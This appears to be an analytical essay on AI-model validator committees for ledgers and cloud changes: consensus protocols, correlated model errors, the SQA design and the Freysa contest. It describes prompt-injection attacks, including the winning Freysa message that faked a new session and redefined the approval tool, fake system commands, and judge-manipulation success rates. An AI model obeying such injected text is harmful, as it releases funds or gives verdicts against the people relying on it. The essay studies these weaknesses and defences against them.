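| Free prose | 25° | 39° | 38° |
| Fixed fields | 19° | 36° | 39° |
| At most six words | 1° | 25° | 39° |

When agents answer in free prose, the typical hostile answer falls within the range that covers nine-tenths of the honest ones, but when they answer in six words, it falls well outside. This is because honest agents copying a figure from the same document mostly use the same words, while a false answer has to use different ones. GenLayer's equivalence tests can benefit from this when they compare only the fields that matter. At that point the encoder hardly seems necessary, as Xu and colleagues admit, because a plain text comparison would do.

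The improvement is smaller than it looks in the table. If the protocol can reject at most 5% of honest answers, the encoder still misses half of the hostile six-word answers. The experiment also covered only eight tasks and used cruder attacks than the main test.

In a comparison across 50 tasks, Xu and colleagues found that a simple test counting the words a rationale shares with the others caught between 38 and 80 per cent of attacks in free prose, while the encoder caught at most 8 per cent. This undermines their claim, made at one point, that no filter of any kind can work on free prose. An attacker could presumably beat the word count by using the honest agents' vocabulary to say the opposite, but nobody has tried that yet.

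The results also depend heavily on what an attacker tries to do. An earlier version of the study reported that no hostile agent entered the certified group when the attackers could read the honest answers first. Xu and colleagues withdrew that safety claim after noticing that those attackers had always backed a different verdict from the majority's. The protocol compares reasons only among agents that share a verdict, so the attack had never tested that comparison.

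### A wrong verdict with valid signatures

While checking their own protocol, Xu and colleagues found a true safety failure. On one claim, five of the eight honest agents answered "insufficient evidence" and three answered "supported". Both hostile agents also voted "supported", which tied the vote at five each. The protocol's published tie-breaking rule favors "supported". Five signatures are a quorum, and the five rationales were similar enough to pass, so the protocol certified the verdict that most honest agents had rejected.

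Refusing ties, which takes four extra lines of code, stops this particular attack. To guarantee that the winning verdict is the one most of the honest agents favour, the protocol must require a lead greater than the number of hostile agents, so that the verdict would still win without their votes. With two hostile agents, the lead must be at least three.

The guarantee reduces liveness. Under the original rules, the protocol reached a decision on 90 per cent of tasks, or 92 per cent when the hostile agents could read the honest answers before voting. Requiring a lead of three lowered those figures to 72 and 64 per cent. A ledger that adopted the stricter rule would leave roughly a third of its cases undecided, and these would have to be handled some other way.

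### Two designs for ledgers that deliberate

*Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network based on juries, in which every node runs a language model. Each model first answers the question separately. The models then read one another's answers and may revise their own, for a fixed number of turns. The network stores the entire discussion on the ledger if they all agree, and adds an empty block if they don't.

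The system runs on a modified version of the software of an existing blockchain, Nimiq. It was tested mainly on school mathematics problems, where it got 80 per cent right. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters became more accurate as the discussion went on. Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters stopped improving or got worse, perhaps because a model that can't recognise a right answer easily drops it when other agents argue against it.

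Pokharel and colleagues say that blocks took up to 150 seconds to produce and stayed under 30 kilobytes. Their own timings for reaching agreement are all longer, from 153 seconds for three agents with two turns of discussion to 332 seconds for five agents with three turns.

Requiring unanimity is a bigger problem than speed because it lets any participant block agreement. The formal definition requires only the honest agents to agree, but the network has no way to identify them. None of the reported tests includes a hostile agent. The proof of consistency in the appendix assumes its conclusion, that every honest agent gives the same answer after enough rounds. The stalled groups of honest Qwen models are a reason to doubt this.

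The accompanying proof of liveness is sound in a narrow sense, because a failed discussion still produces an empty block and the chain keeps growing. The publisher and the translator would get no decision in that case, though the rules allow a different group of agents to take up the question again.

The other design responds to perceived problems with BlockAgents, a 2024 framework in which some models propose answers and others judge them. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), the first judge to assemble a valid block becomes the leader, and its block goes through several rounds of debate until a majority accepts it. If the block fails, a new leader starts again. Jo and Park object that a run of hostile leaders could delay a decision for a long time, and that a majority may accept a leader's mediocre answer when a better one is available.

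Their replacement, DecentLLMs, has no leader. Several worker models answer the question at the same time, and evaluator models mark every answer out of 20 on each of five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts. The protocol combines each answer's marks by computing their geometric median, the set of five marks with the smallest total distance from those the evaluators gave. An outlier shifts the geometric median much less than it would shift an average. The protocol then selects the answer with the highest combined marks.

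On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a system that needs a two-thirds vote and 50 for one that needs a majority. They got the two lower scores without holding votes, by assuming that the leader always proposed the answer ranked about a third of the way down the list in the two-thirds system and halfway down in the majority system. Those scores therefore reflect an unlucky leader, and a luckier one would have done better.

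DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision, regardless of the number of hostile agents. The systems with leaders slowed down steadily as that number grew in a simulation of the worst case, where one hostile leader follows another.

The design assumes that most of the evaluators are honest. To test its limits, Jo and Park took eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones, which gave full marks to a hostile worker's answer and zero to every other answer. With six hostile evaluators, the system still chose a correct answer. With seven, it chose the hostile worker's answer, although the honest evaluators still outnumbered the hostile ones eight to seven. Jo and Park say that seven exceeds the method's theoretical limit, but seven is within the limit given by a formula earlier in their paper.

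The likely cause is again that honest models disagree. In the same example, GPT-4o scored one wrong answer 94 out of 100, while Qwen3-235B, a much larger relative of the models in the number game, scored it 17. Seven identical sets of marks can outweigh eight scattered ones. If the honest evaluators' marks stayed as printed, a plain median of the totals would have kept a correct answer ahead, by 66 to 39. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* makes the related criticism that the method is brittle when scores vary widely.

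The hostile answers were also easy to spot, because Jo and Park made them by inserting advertisements and altering numbers. Honest evaluators would score a plausible wrong answer higher, so it could win with fewer hostile evaluators.

### The missing proof

Jo and Park's paper does not contain a proof that Chu (2026) attributes to it in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. Chu writes that Jo and Park "prove" that agents with random outputs need new verification primitives, meaning basic tools for checking one another's work, and that no classical protocol provides them.

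The paper contains no theorems or proofs, though it mentions the challenge of getting consistent outputs from language models for smart contracts as future work. It relies on existing tools. Digital signatures identify the agents, a published broadcast protocol ensures that all evaluators receive the same answers, and the geometric median was well known long before language models. Chu's bibliography also lists the paper twice, with different sets of authors, so the mistake may have begun with muddled notes.

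The claim could be true even without the proof, but I think it is too strong. As in the earlier example with four validators, classical voting prevents conflicting records as long as the software keeps each model's first answer, however random that answer was.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for the same safety guarantee, a protocol that also compares agents' reasons can never decide more cases than one that only counts their verdicts. In their setup with ten agents, two of them hostile, suppose at least seven give the same verdict for similar reasons. At most three can have voted for anything else, so the verdict leads by at least four votes. Two hostile agents can't account for a lead that large, so counting verdicts alone would have been just as safe. When Xu and colleagues ran both kinds of protocol on 50 tasks, the two decided exactly the same ones.

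However, counting votes can't show that the honest agents are right. Their most common verdict differed from the benchmark's reference answer on 14 of the 50 tasks. Some of those reference answers go further than the evidence the agents saw, so the agents weren't necessarily at fault each time. But where they were, a better voting protocol would still have accepted the wrong verdict.

### From small models to real money

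The number game probably exaggerates the risk that validators on a ledger would fail to agree or fail to notice that they had agreed. A simulator delivered the messages, counted the votes to stop and enforced the deadline, but the agents had to find a common number themselves and recognise when they had done so. On a blockchain, validators usually vote on a specific proposal and software detects the quorum, so agreement can't go unnoticed. Most disputes also have a better and a worse answer, which gives honest models something to converge on.

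It may also underestimate current models. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters raised the success rate from 16 to 67 per cent, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable than either. Nobody appears to have published a repeat using those newer models. The strongest models in any of these tests were Jo and Park's evaluators, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. Those models marked answers separately and never had to negotiate, so their results are weak evidence of whether a group of them would stall.

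The results look better than they should because the agents had nothing at stake. In the number game, the hostile agents were small models following a short prompt. Someone trying to win a $10,000 dispute could use a stronger model than the validators do, and test arguments on copies of the validators' models until one worked. A defence that fails against the weaker opponent, as the encoder did, would also fail on a real ledger. The rarity of bad values in the number game is much weaker evidence about real ledgers, because no agent was trying to produce one.

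## Semantic Quorum Assurance: choosing validators that fail differently

A larger committee is more reliable only if its members don't all make the same mistakes. Semantic Quorum Assurance (SQA), a design from June 2026, therefore tries to select validators that make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The argument for asking several judges goes back to the jury theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its conditions: the question has two possible answers, one of them right; every member votes; each has the same better-than-even chance of being right; and they vote independently, so one member's mistake makes no other member's mistake more likely. Under these conditions, if a group with an odd number of members decides by majority, its chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

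If five jurors are each wrong on 20 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, a majority is wrong in 5.8 per cent of cases. If half of each juror's errors instead fall on cases that every model gets wrong, those cases make up 10 per cent of the total. Each juror is then wrong on one in nine of the remaining cases, and if those errors are independent, a majority is wrong on about 1.2 per cent of them. Overall, the majority is wrong in 11.0 per cent of cases, although each juror's error rate is still 20 per cent.

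| Jurors | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.05% |
| 23 | 0.06% | 10.00% |

The right-hand column never falls below 10 per cent, whatever the jury size. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a jury grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases on which its members are more likely to be wrong than right. Shared difficulty alone does less harm. If a confusing document cuts every model's chance of being right from 80 to 60 per cent, a large enough jury will still reach the right answer.

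Appeals to larger panels, like GenLayer's, correct an unlucky draw of jurors but can't correct an error that every juror makes. In the example, nine-tenths of the first panel's wrong rulings come from cases that every model gets wrong, and each larger panel would repeat those errors. A party who had wrongly lost would therefore have at most a 9.4 per cent chance of a reversal. An appeal over 500 coins needs about a 15 per cent chance to justify a bond of 100, so the party would do better not to appeal.

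Shared errors also make a unanimous vote less reliable. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives a formula for the probability that a verdict is right, given its margin and assuming that jurors err independently. Under that formula, a 3–2 verdict from the five jurors is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single juror, and a unanimous verdict is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If half the errors are shared, a 3–2 verdict is right 89 per cent of the time and a unanimous one only 83 per cent, because the cases that every juror gets wrong all produce unanimous votes.

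### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard where each question had three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

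Models from the same company shared more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A network that used company names to judge whether validators were different would have counted these two as different.

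Accurate models often agree simply because they are often right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) subtracted this kind of agreement and found, among 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

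They also had models grade other models' answers, and the graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. On a network where validators review a leader's answer, this bias would help a leader that runs the same kind of model as its reviewers.

On a yes-or-no question, two wrong validators always give the same answer, so the important figure is how often they are wrong on the same case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about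 94 per cent of the time.

A standard formula expresses this loss as an equivalent number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when they always coincide. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The five jurors in the example have a similar correlation, 0.44, when half their errors are shared, so the example is plausible.

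Some of the errors Kohli counted may be defensible readings, because the reference answers were the majority views of 100 people and a third of the questions came from those that people disagreed on most. The models still agreed with one another far more than the difficulty of the questions could explain.

Newer models still tend to make mistakes together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to 3.5, although they were right much less often.

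Adding five judges running the small models to six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, while the GPT, Claude and Grok panel alone was right 93.3 per cent. The study's introduction describes the mixed panel as the most accurate, which was true on a second set of questions, about safety, but not on this one. A validator that fails differently from the others can still make the committee worse because it fails more often.

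Running one model several times gives almost no protection. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models. Repeated runs of the same model typically had a correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three runs was hardly better than a single run. A new random seed, which GenLayer's co-founder proposed as a solution when validators use identical models, therefore doesn't help much.

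For open models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. These figures measure correlation between the leanings behind the votes, and are higher than the correlations between errors. In Li and Hai's simplest model, if validators are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and have a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited number of them would reach a wrong majority in about 14 per cent of cases.

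Two other studies tested models on tasks closer to those of a ledger. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An oracle that queries several models about real events may therefore get similar errors from them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

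Changing the type of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models share errors even with decision models, a different kind of AI judge. A designer who wants validators that fail differently has to measure their failures, because validators with different labels can still make the same errors.

### From proposal to execution

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) builds such a measurement into the choice of validators. The paper focuses on cloud computing, where AI agents now delete files and change firewalls on live systems. In one example, an agent has to free space on a nearly full backup disk. It decides to delete the contents of a folder called "active", which it takes for backups still in progress. The folder holds the only copies from which the database could be restored. Ordinary checks would let the deletion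 through because the agent has permission and the command is valid.

Under SQA the agent can't run the command itself. It submits an execution contract, which specifies the change and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, for instance that a usable backup exists. It also submits an evidence chain, a signed log of what it observed, which tools it ran and why it wants the change. Each validator's signature covers cryptographic hashes of both documents, so nobody can reuse an approval for a different change.

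The system then scores the possible consequences from 0 to 1. The base score is the largest of three numbers: the change's reach multiplied by the privileges it needs, its irreversibility, and the sensitivity of the data. (The operator can scale down the last two.) Taking the largest, and not the average, stops a disastrous deletion from looking moderate because it affects only one disk. Missing evidence raises the score:

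R = 1 − (1 − R_base)(1 − ηU)

U is the uncertainty in the evidence, and η sets how much that uncertainty counts. If the deletion has a base score of 0.8 and both U and η are 0.5, the final score is 1 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.85.

Next, the system estimates which validators tend to fail together. It takes past cases with known answers, marks each validator's verdict as a success or a failure, and computes the correlation between every pair. It does this separately for each field, since two models might make the same mistakes about databases but not about firewalls. If two validators use the same model family and there is no good evidence about them, the system assumes a high correlation, up to 1.

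The software adds validators to the panel one at a time. It ranks the candidates first by their authority in the field, and then by how much variety they would add and whether they fill a required role. It picks the highest-ranked candidate that keeps the correlation between every pair of validators below a cap and doesn't exceed the limits on shared model families and roles. Riskier changes get a lower correlation cap and a larger panel, with two, four or seven validators in the prototype. If no panel satisfies the rules, the system rejects the change or escalates it.

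Each validator is a language model with a specialist role, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. It works in a sealed environment with a read-only copy of the relevant data and returns a signed yes or no with its reasons. The system attaches a confidence score that depends on the validator's record, because models can be confidently wrong.

The system multiplies each approving validator's authority weight by its confidence and adds up the results. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the consequence score. Three approvals with weights of 1 and confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 2.4, which would pass a threshold of 2 but not one of 2.5. An ordinary no vote doesn't change the total, but certain critical roles can veto the change with a confident no, whatever the total. For example, a backup reviewer that recognised the last restore points could save the database alone.

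Only the final component, the execution gate, can make the change. It checks the signatures, reruns the selection to confirm that the right validators voted, and confirms that the vote applies to the current state of the system. He and Yu argue that no change can bypass this procedure as long as the gate works and its keys are safe, but they don't claim that every approved change is good.

### Two mistakes in 600 runs

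He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 invented scenarios about servers, databases and access rights. They labelled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous, and used 100 of the 500 to set the weights and estimate the correlations. The main results cover 120 unsafe and 250 safe scenarios from the other 400, each run five times.

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
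| Agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full SQA | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| SQA without diversity | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| SQA without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| SQA without confidence weighting | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| SQA with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The 0.3 per cent amounts to about two approvals in 600 runs. SQA also refused safe changes in about 39 of 1,250 runs, fewer than the self-reviewing agent. The vetoes seem worthwhile, since they cut unsafe approvals by 3.4 percentage points and added half a point to wrongful refusals. The median delay was 1.45 seconds with two validators and 4.12 seconds with seven, and each check cost between half a cent and 8 cents.

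The comparisons give SQA an advantage, though. He and Yu call the 18.5 per cent method "single-agent validation", but that agent was checking its own work. They don't report results for a single, separate specialist validator, so the results don't show how much of the improvement required a committee. The panel of copies ran on a small, fast model, while SQA could also use two leading ones.

Their stress test suggests that differences between the validators' errors explain less than half of SQA's advantage over the copies. They simulated panels whose errors were increasingly correlated. When the errors coincided completely, SQA approved 8.4 per cent of unsafe changes and the copies approved 21.0 per cent. The gap was 12.6 points, down from 20.7 in the main test. The remaining advantage must come from other factors, such as stronger models, specialist roles, thresholds and vetoes.

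The roles seem to matter a great deal, since unsafe approvals rose to 14.8 per cent when He and Yu replaced the specialist instructions with generic ones. Telling a model to look for a specific problem, such as lost backups, may help as much as finding another model that misses different problems.

Li and Hai reached a compatible result with their own committees. They compared a simple majority with voting thresholds that accounted for the losses from wrong approvals and wrong rejections. About 82 per cent of the improvement came from considering these losses, and only 18 per cent from also modelling correlation. This supports SQA's risk-dependent threshold more than its correlation estimates.

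Those estimates also rest on few cases. The calibration set had 90 scenarios with clear answers, or about 30 for each of the three fields. A validator that was wrong one time in ten would have made about three mistakes per field, too few to judge reliably whether another validator makes the same ones. The test set is small too, so even a perfect record on 120 unsafe scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of 2.5 per cent.

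### Why checking pairs is not enough

SQA limits the correlation between any two validators, but a panel can have as many as seven. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often an entire group fails together. Two committees of three show the problem:

| Share of cases | Committee A | Committee B |
|---|---|---|
| All three wrong | 10% | 0% |
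| Exactly two wrong | 0% | 30% |
| Exactly one wrong | 30% | 0% |
| All three right | 60% | 70% |

In both committees, each validator is wrong on 20 per cent of cases, and any two are wrong together on 10 per cent. The correlation between any two validators' errors is therefore 0.375 in both committees, so a cap on that correlation would accept both or reject both. Yet a majority is wrong on 10 per cent of cases in committee A and 30 per cent in committee B. If approval had to be unanimous, committee A would still wrongly approve some cases, but committee B never would.

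Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no vote among them could have produced the right answer to those. A common statistical model, the Gaussian copula, predicted from the pairwise correlations that all 67 would fail on only 2.3 per cent. He and Yu used the same kind of statistical model in their stress test, so its results may be too optimistic.

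The error is probably smaller for small panels. Chen found that it grows with the number of models, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reports that a Gaussian copula matched the pattern of simultaneous errors well for 12 models on medical questions. He and Yu acknowledge that pairwise estimates may miss failures shared by three or more validators, and recommend testing for them. The most direct test is to give whole panels old cases with known answers and count how often they reach a wrong verdict.

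### Moving the design to a ledger

In He and Yu's setting, one organisation registers the validators and runs the gate, but a public ledger has no such organisation. Its operators could claim to run different models while all using the cheapest, so the network would need some way to check which models they run ("Gensyn: making a model's verdict reproducible"). Without that check, the correlation table might describe models that nobody is running.

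The method also needs past cases with known answers. He and Yu could label their scenarios by asking whether a change would break a stated condition, such as keeping a usable backup. The publisher and the translator have no comparable test for whether a translation is "faithful and fit to print". A network could use human verdicts instead, though those can be wrong too.

Leaving out the 40 ambiguous scenarios matters more for a ledger than for a cloud system. The evidence in them was incomplete, and a cautious validator was supposed to refuse or escalate. An administrator can usually wait for more information before deleting a folder. But people often take a payment dispute to a panel because the evidence is unclear, and a refusal favours one of them by leaving the money where it is.

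SQA's choice of validators is also predictable. The gate must be able to repeat it, so the same contract, system state and list of validators always produce the same panel. An attacker who knew those inputs could work out who would vote and tailor the evidence to those validators' models. The contract's wording also affects how the software breaks ties, so the attacker could try harmless rewordings until a more favorable panel came up. Drawing the panel at random after submission would prevent this but make the gate's check more complicated.

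SQA's designers produced all the evidence for it: they wrote the scenarios, checked the labels and built the prototype. The unsafe scenarios are operational mistakes, such as deleting the only backup, and none of the listed types involves text written to fool the validators (see "Freysa: a language model guarding funds against persuasion"). The 0.3 per cent figure is therefore promising for accidents in cloud systems, but it is weak evidence of how SQA would perform on a ledger where somebody profits from a wrong vote.

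### Validators that collude

Validators may also vote alike because their operators have agreed to. SQA disables each validator's network connection, except for a controlled link to its model, and destroys the validator's environment after the vote. He and Yu also argue that the weights and thresholds prevent a compromised validator from approving a change alone.

Several operators could still agree on a vote beforehand, even if their software were perfectly isolated. If they voted honestly until a case was valuable enough to steal, the correlation estimates wouldn't expose them, and their good record would have earned them more weight by then.

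## Freysa: a language model guarding funds against persuasion

SQA's designers did not test it against text written to fool the validators. A public contest in November 2024 tested one language model, Freysa, almost entirely against such text. The organisers gave Freysa control of a cryptocurrency prize, told it never to give the money away, and charged people to try to persuade it to release the money. No committee could outvote Freysa and nobody could appeal its decisions, so a single mistake would lose the whole prize.

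### 482 messages

The game opened on 22 November on Base, a network built on top of Ethereum. Under Freysa's instructions, sending the money counted as failure whatever anyone said, and this rule could never change. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10 and each later message cost 0.78 per cent more than the one before, up to a cap of $4,500. Seventy per cent of every fee went into the prize, so the prize grew with each failed attempt.

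Players posed as security auditors, argued philosophy and tried emotional appeals. The first 481 messages failed, and a player called p0pular.eth won the entire prize with the 482nd.

The model had one tool for approving a transfer and another for rejecting it. The winning message imitated the start of a new session, redefined the approval tool as a way of accepting deposits, and then offered a small donation. The model used the approval tool to accept the donation, and the software behind the tool paid out all the funds. The player did not have to persuade Freysa to break its rule against sending money, because the model treated the transfer as a deposit.

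Accounts agree on 482 messages from 195 players but give slightly different dollar amounts. The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans* puts the prize at $47,316.05 and the fee for the last message at $449.22. Simon Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, gives about $45,000 and $444.36. Players paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, so the dollar figures depend on the exchange rate used. The Decoder reports the prize as 13.19 ether, or about $47,000.

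The Decoder also says that fees reached $4,500, which was only the cap, and that the average message cost $418.93. At that average, players would have paid more than $200,000, far too much for a prize of this size. Under the published formula, the average is about $110 and the last message costs about $420, so $418.93 is probably the final price. The formula also gives total fees of about $53,000, and 70 per cent of that is $37,000. The organisers may have put in some money at the start, and a rise in the price of ether would also help to explain why the prize was larger.

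Freysa resisted 99.8 per cent of the messages but lost all the funds it was guarding. At the final price per message, an attempt was worth paying for if its chance of success was better than about one in 105. On GenLayer, where a dispute may cost only a few cents, a dishonest translator could take on many jobs and try a different text in each.

### The later rounds

Players also won the later rounds. The payouts in the table come from The Block for the first three rounds listed and from Alea Research, a crypto research firm, for the last two.

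| Round | What players had to do | Payout |
|---|---|---|
| Act I | Get Freysa to release the prize | $47,316 |
| Act II | The same, with fees capped at $20 | $12,920 |
| Act III | Get Freysa to say "I love you" in a conversation of five messages | $20,843 |
| Meme Engine | Write the best entry for a guide to memes | $15,632 |
| Encyclopedia Galactica | Write entries for a store of essential knowledge | $6,842 |

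Act II is the most informative because it repeated the original task after the organisers had seen how the first player won, and somebody still won it in a similar way. Act III is weaker evidence about guarding money because its aim was to get the model to express affection. The organisers hid the model's instructions at first but revealed them gradually over seven days, so the result doesn't show whether keeping them secret would have protected the prize.

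The last two rounds were writing contests with a prize for the best entry, so a payout didn't in itself mean that the model had failed. But Alea reports that the winner of the Meme Engine triggered Freysa's test framework with a fake system command instead of writing a good entry.

Alea also describes a second model, a "guardian angel", that screened messages for manipulation, but doesn't specify which rounds used it. The system it describes also included secure hardware that could prove the decisions were the model's own. The hardware would not have prevented the loss of the first prize, because the model itself approved the transfer.

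### Why more validators may not help

Suppose a thief tries to spend Alice's coins with a forged signature. Each validator runs the same mathematical test on the signature, and the forgery fails on every machine. The thief can't improve the forgery's chances by wording the transaction more persuasively, because the test doesn't depend on what the words mean.

A model judging the publisher's dispute with the translator has to read the translation, which the translator wrote, and the original text and complaint, which the publisher supplies. Either party can therefore include text addressed to the model. The model receives its instructions and the evidence together as text, with no reliable barrier between them, so many validators may treat a sentence in the evidence as an instruction.

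On GenLayer, a dishonest leader could also try to manipulate the other validators' models, because some equivalence tests have those models read the leader's answer, which could contain text designed to influence them. The same checks can catch a leader that someone else has fooled, and GenLayer's *Universal Attacks* lists them among its defences against attack texts that work on many models.

Hostile text doesn't have to contain an instruction. The translator could include a fake review praising the translation, or a confident but misleading argument about style. Because a panel is supposed to consider arguments, a filter can't remove everything persuasive.

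GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* argues that fooling three out of five models is less likely than fooling a single model. That is true only if the text fools each model less than half the time. The table shows the chance of fooling a majority when each model is fooled independently of the others.

| Chance of fooling each model | Majority of 5 fooled | Majority of 11 fooled |
|---|---|---|
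| 30% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 75.3% |

In the bottom row, a larger panel makes the attack more likely to succeed. An appeal would then favour the attacker, even though the honest party pays for it.

Experiments have produced rates that high. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested prompt injection on five models acting as judges, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The most successful attacks worked 73.8 per cent of the time, and smaller models were more vulnerable. Attacks transferred between models at rates of 50.5 to 62.6 per cent. If a text transferred to each member of a panel at those rates, requiring a majority vote from five models would be no safer than relying on one. Maloyan and Namiot still recommend committees of different models, which help against weaker attacks.

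Those models are old, and newer ones resist better. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that strong prompt injections succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt and about a third of the time with ten. The test covered AI agents, not judges, but Freysa's players also benefited from repeated attempts. A validator that resists a typical attack may still fail against someone who can keep trying.

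### Buterin's dilemma

Before the contest, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had made a more general case against such uses of AI in his January 2024 essay *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*. He was fairly optimistic about AI programs that take part in a market with fixed rules. An AI trader can lose its own money by making a mistake, but this doesn't change the rules for everyone else. He was much more cautious about making an AI model part of the rules, for example as a judge whose verdict a contract enforces.

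He argues that a designer has two bad options. If the model is closed, outsiders can't verify how it works, so they have to trust whoever runs it, as they would with a centralised service. If the model is open, an attacker can download it, test texts privately until one works, and submit only that one to the live network.

Willison points out that Freysa's prompt and source code were public, which he thinks makes such a contest more credible than one with a hidden prompt. Players could also practice against the real instructions before paying hundreds of dollars to send a message. None of the accounts establishes whether p0pular.eth did so.

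Buterin returned to the subject on X in September 2025, after a demonstration in which ChatGPT followed instructions hidden in a calendar invitation and leaked private emails. He called naive AI governance a bad idea, arguing that if a model allocated funding, people would put jailbreaks (texts meant to override a model's restrictions) and demands for money wherever it might read them. He preferred an open market in which anyone could submit a model, anyone could trigger a spot check of its decisions, and a human jury would evaluate them.

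GenLayer also allows a choice of models and challenges to their decisions, but a challenge there brings in more models, whereas in Buterin's proposal human jurors make the final decision. Jurors can also be fooled, but they are unlikely to fall for a text just because it exploits a weakness in language models.

GenLayer tries to address the dilemma by keeping attackers from knowing exactly what to test their text against. The network draws its panel at random, the validators may run different models, and each can keep its prompts and filters private. A text that works on the attacker's own copy might then fail on several members of the real panel. This should make attacks harder, especially if they depend on exact wording. It is less effective against a text that works on most popular models, since the attacker doesn't need to know which ones the panel will use.

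Private prompts also bring back part of the problem with closed models, because the publisher and the translator can't check whether a validator's prompt leads its model to assess their evidence fairly.

*The Challenges of Semantic Consensus* (jmlago, 2025), an essay defending GenLayer's design, gives a stronger version of the reply. It proposes using a new random seed for each transaction to vary the prompt structure and model settings. An attacker would need a text that worked across all the possible variations, which the essay claims would be computationally infeasible to find, though it offers no experiment to support this. The winning message in the Freysa contest was mostly plain English, and a message that succeeds because of its meaning could still succeed after many changes to the surrounding prompt.

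The same essay also relies on the claim that copies of one model vote independently if they are given different seeds. Even if they did, a hostile text could make every copy more likely to vote the wrong way.

The essay's mathematical guarantee does not rule this out. It requires each honest validator to vote with the eventual majority with probability at least 1 / (2(1 − α)), where α is the share of hostile validators. If 30 per cent are hostile, that probability must be at least 71.4 per cent. But the essay defines the correct outcome here as whatever a very large group of the network's validators would decide. If a text fools nearly all of them, they can meet the requirement by agreeing on the wrong verdict.

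### What greyboxing could stop, and what it could damage

GenLayer's main defence against hostile text is called "greyboxing". The validator's software rewrites or filters the material before the model reads it, and may also change the prompt or the model's settings. GenLayer's *Greyboxing Documentation* makes each operator responsible for its own version, because attackers could study a shared one.

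GenLayer lists the methods but doesn't explain what each might do to honest evidence. The table sets out the likely benefits and risks.

| Step | What it could stop | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|
| Removing invisible characters | Instructions broken up to evade a filter | Persian spelling, which uses such characters inside some words |
| Normalising characters | Text disguised with unusual letter styles | Superscripts, so that 10² becomes 102 |
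| Normalising spaces | Text hidden far below a block of empty lines | Line breaks in a poem or columns in a table |
| Paraphrasing | Attacks that need exact wording | Errors, tone and legal wording that the panel has to judge |
| Splitting words into different pieces for the model | Strings tuned to the way a model normally splits text | Rare names and long numbers |
| Rejecting improbable text | Strings of apparently random characters | Computer code, uncommon languages and clumsy translations |
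| Blurring, adding noise to or recompressing images | Tiny changes to pixels that mislead a model | Small print and traces of editing |
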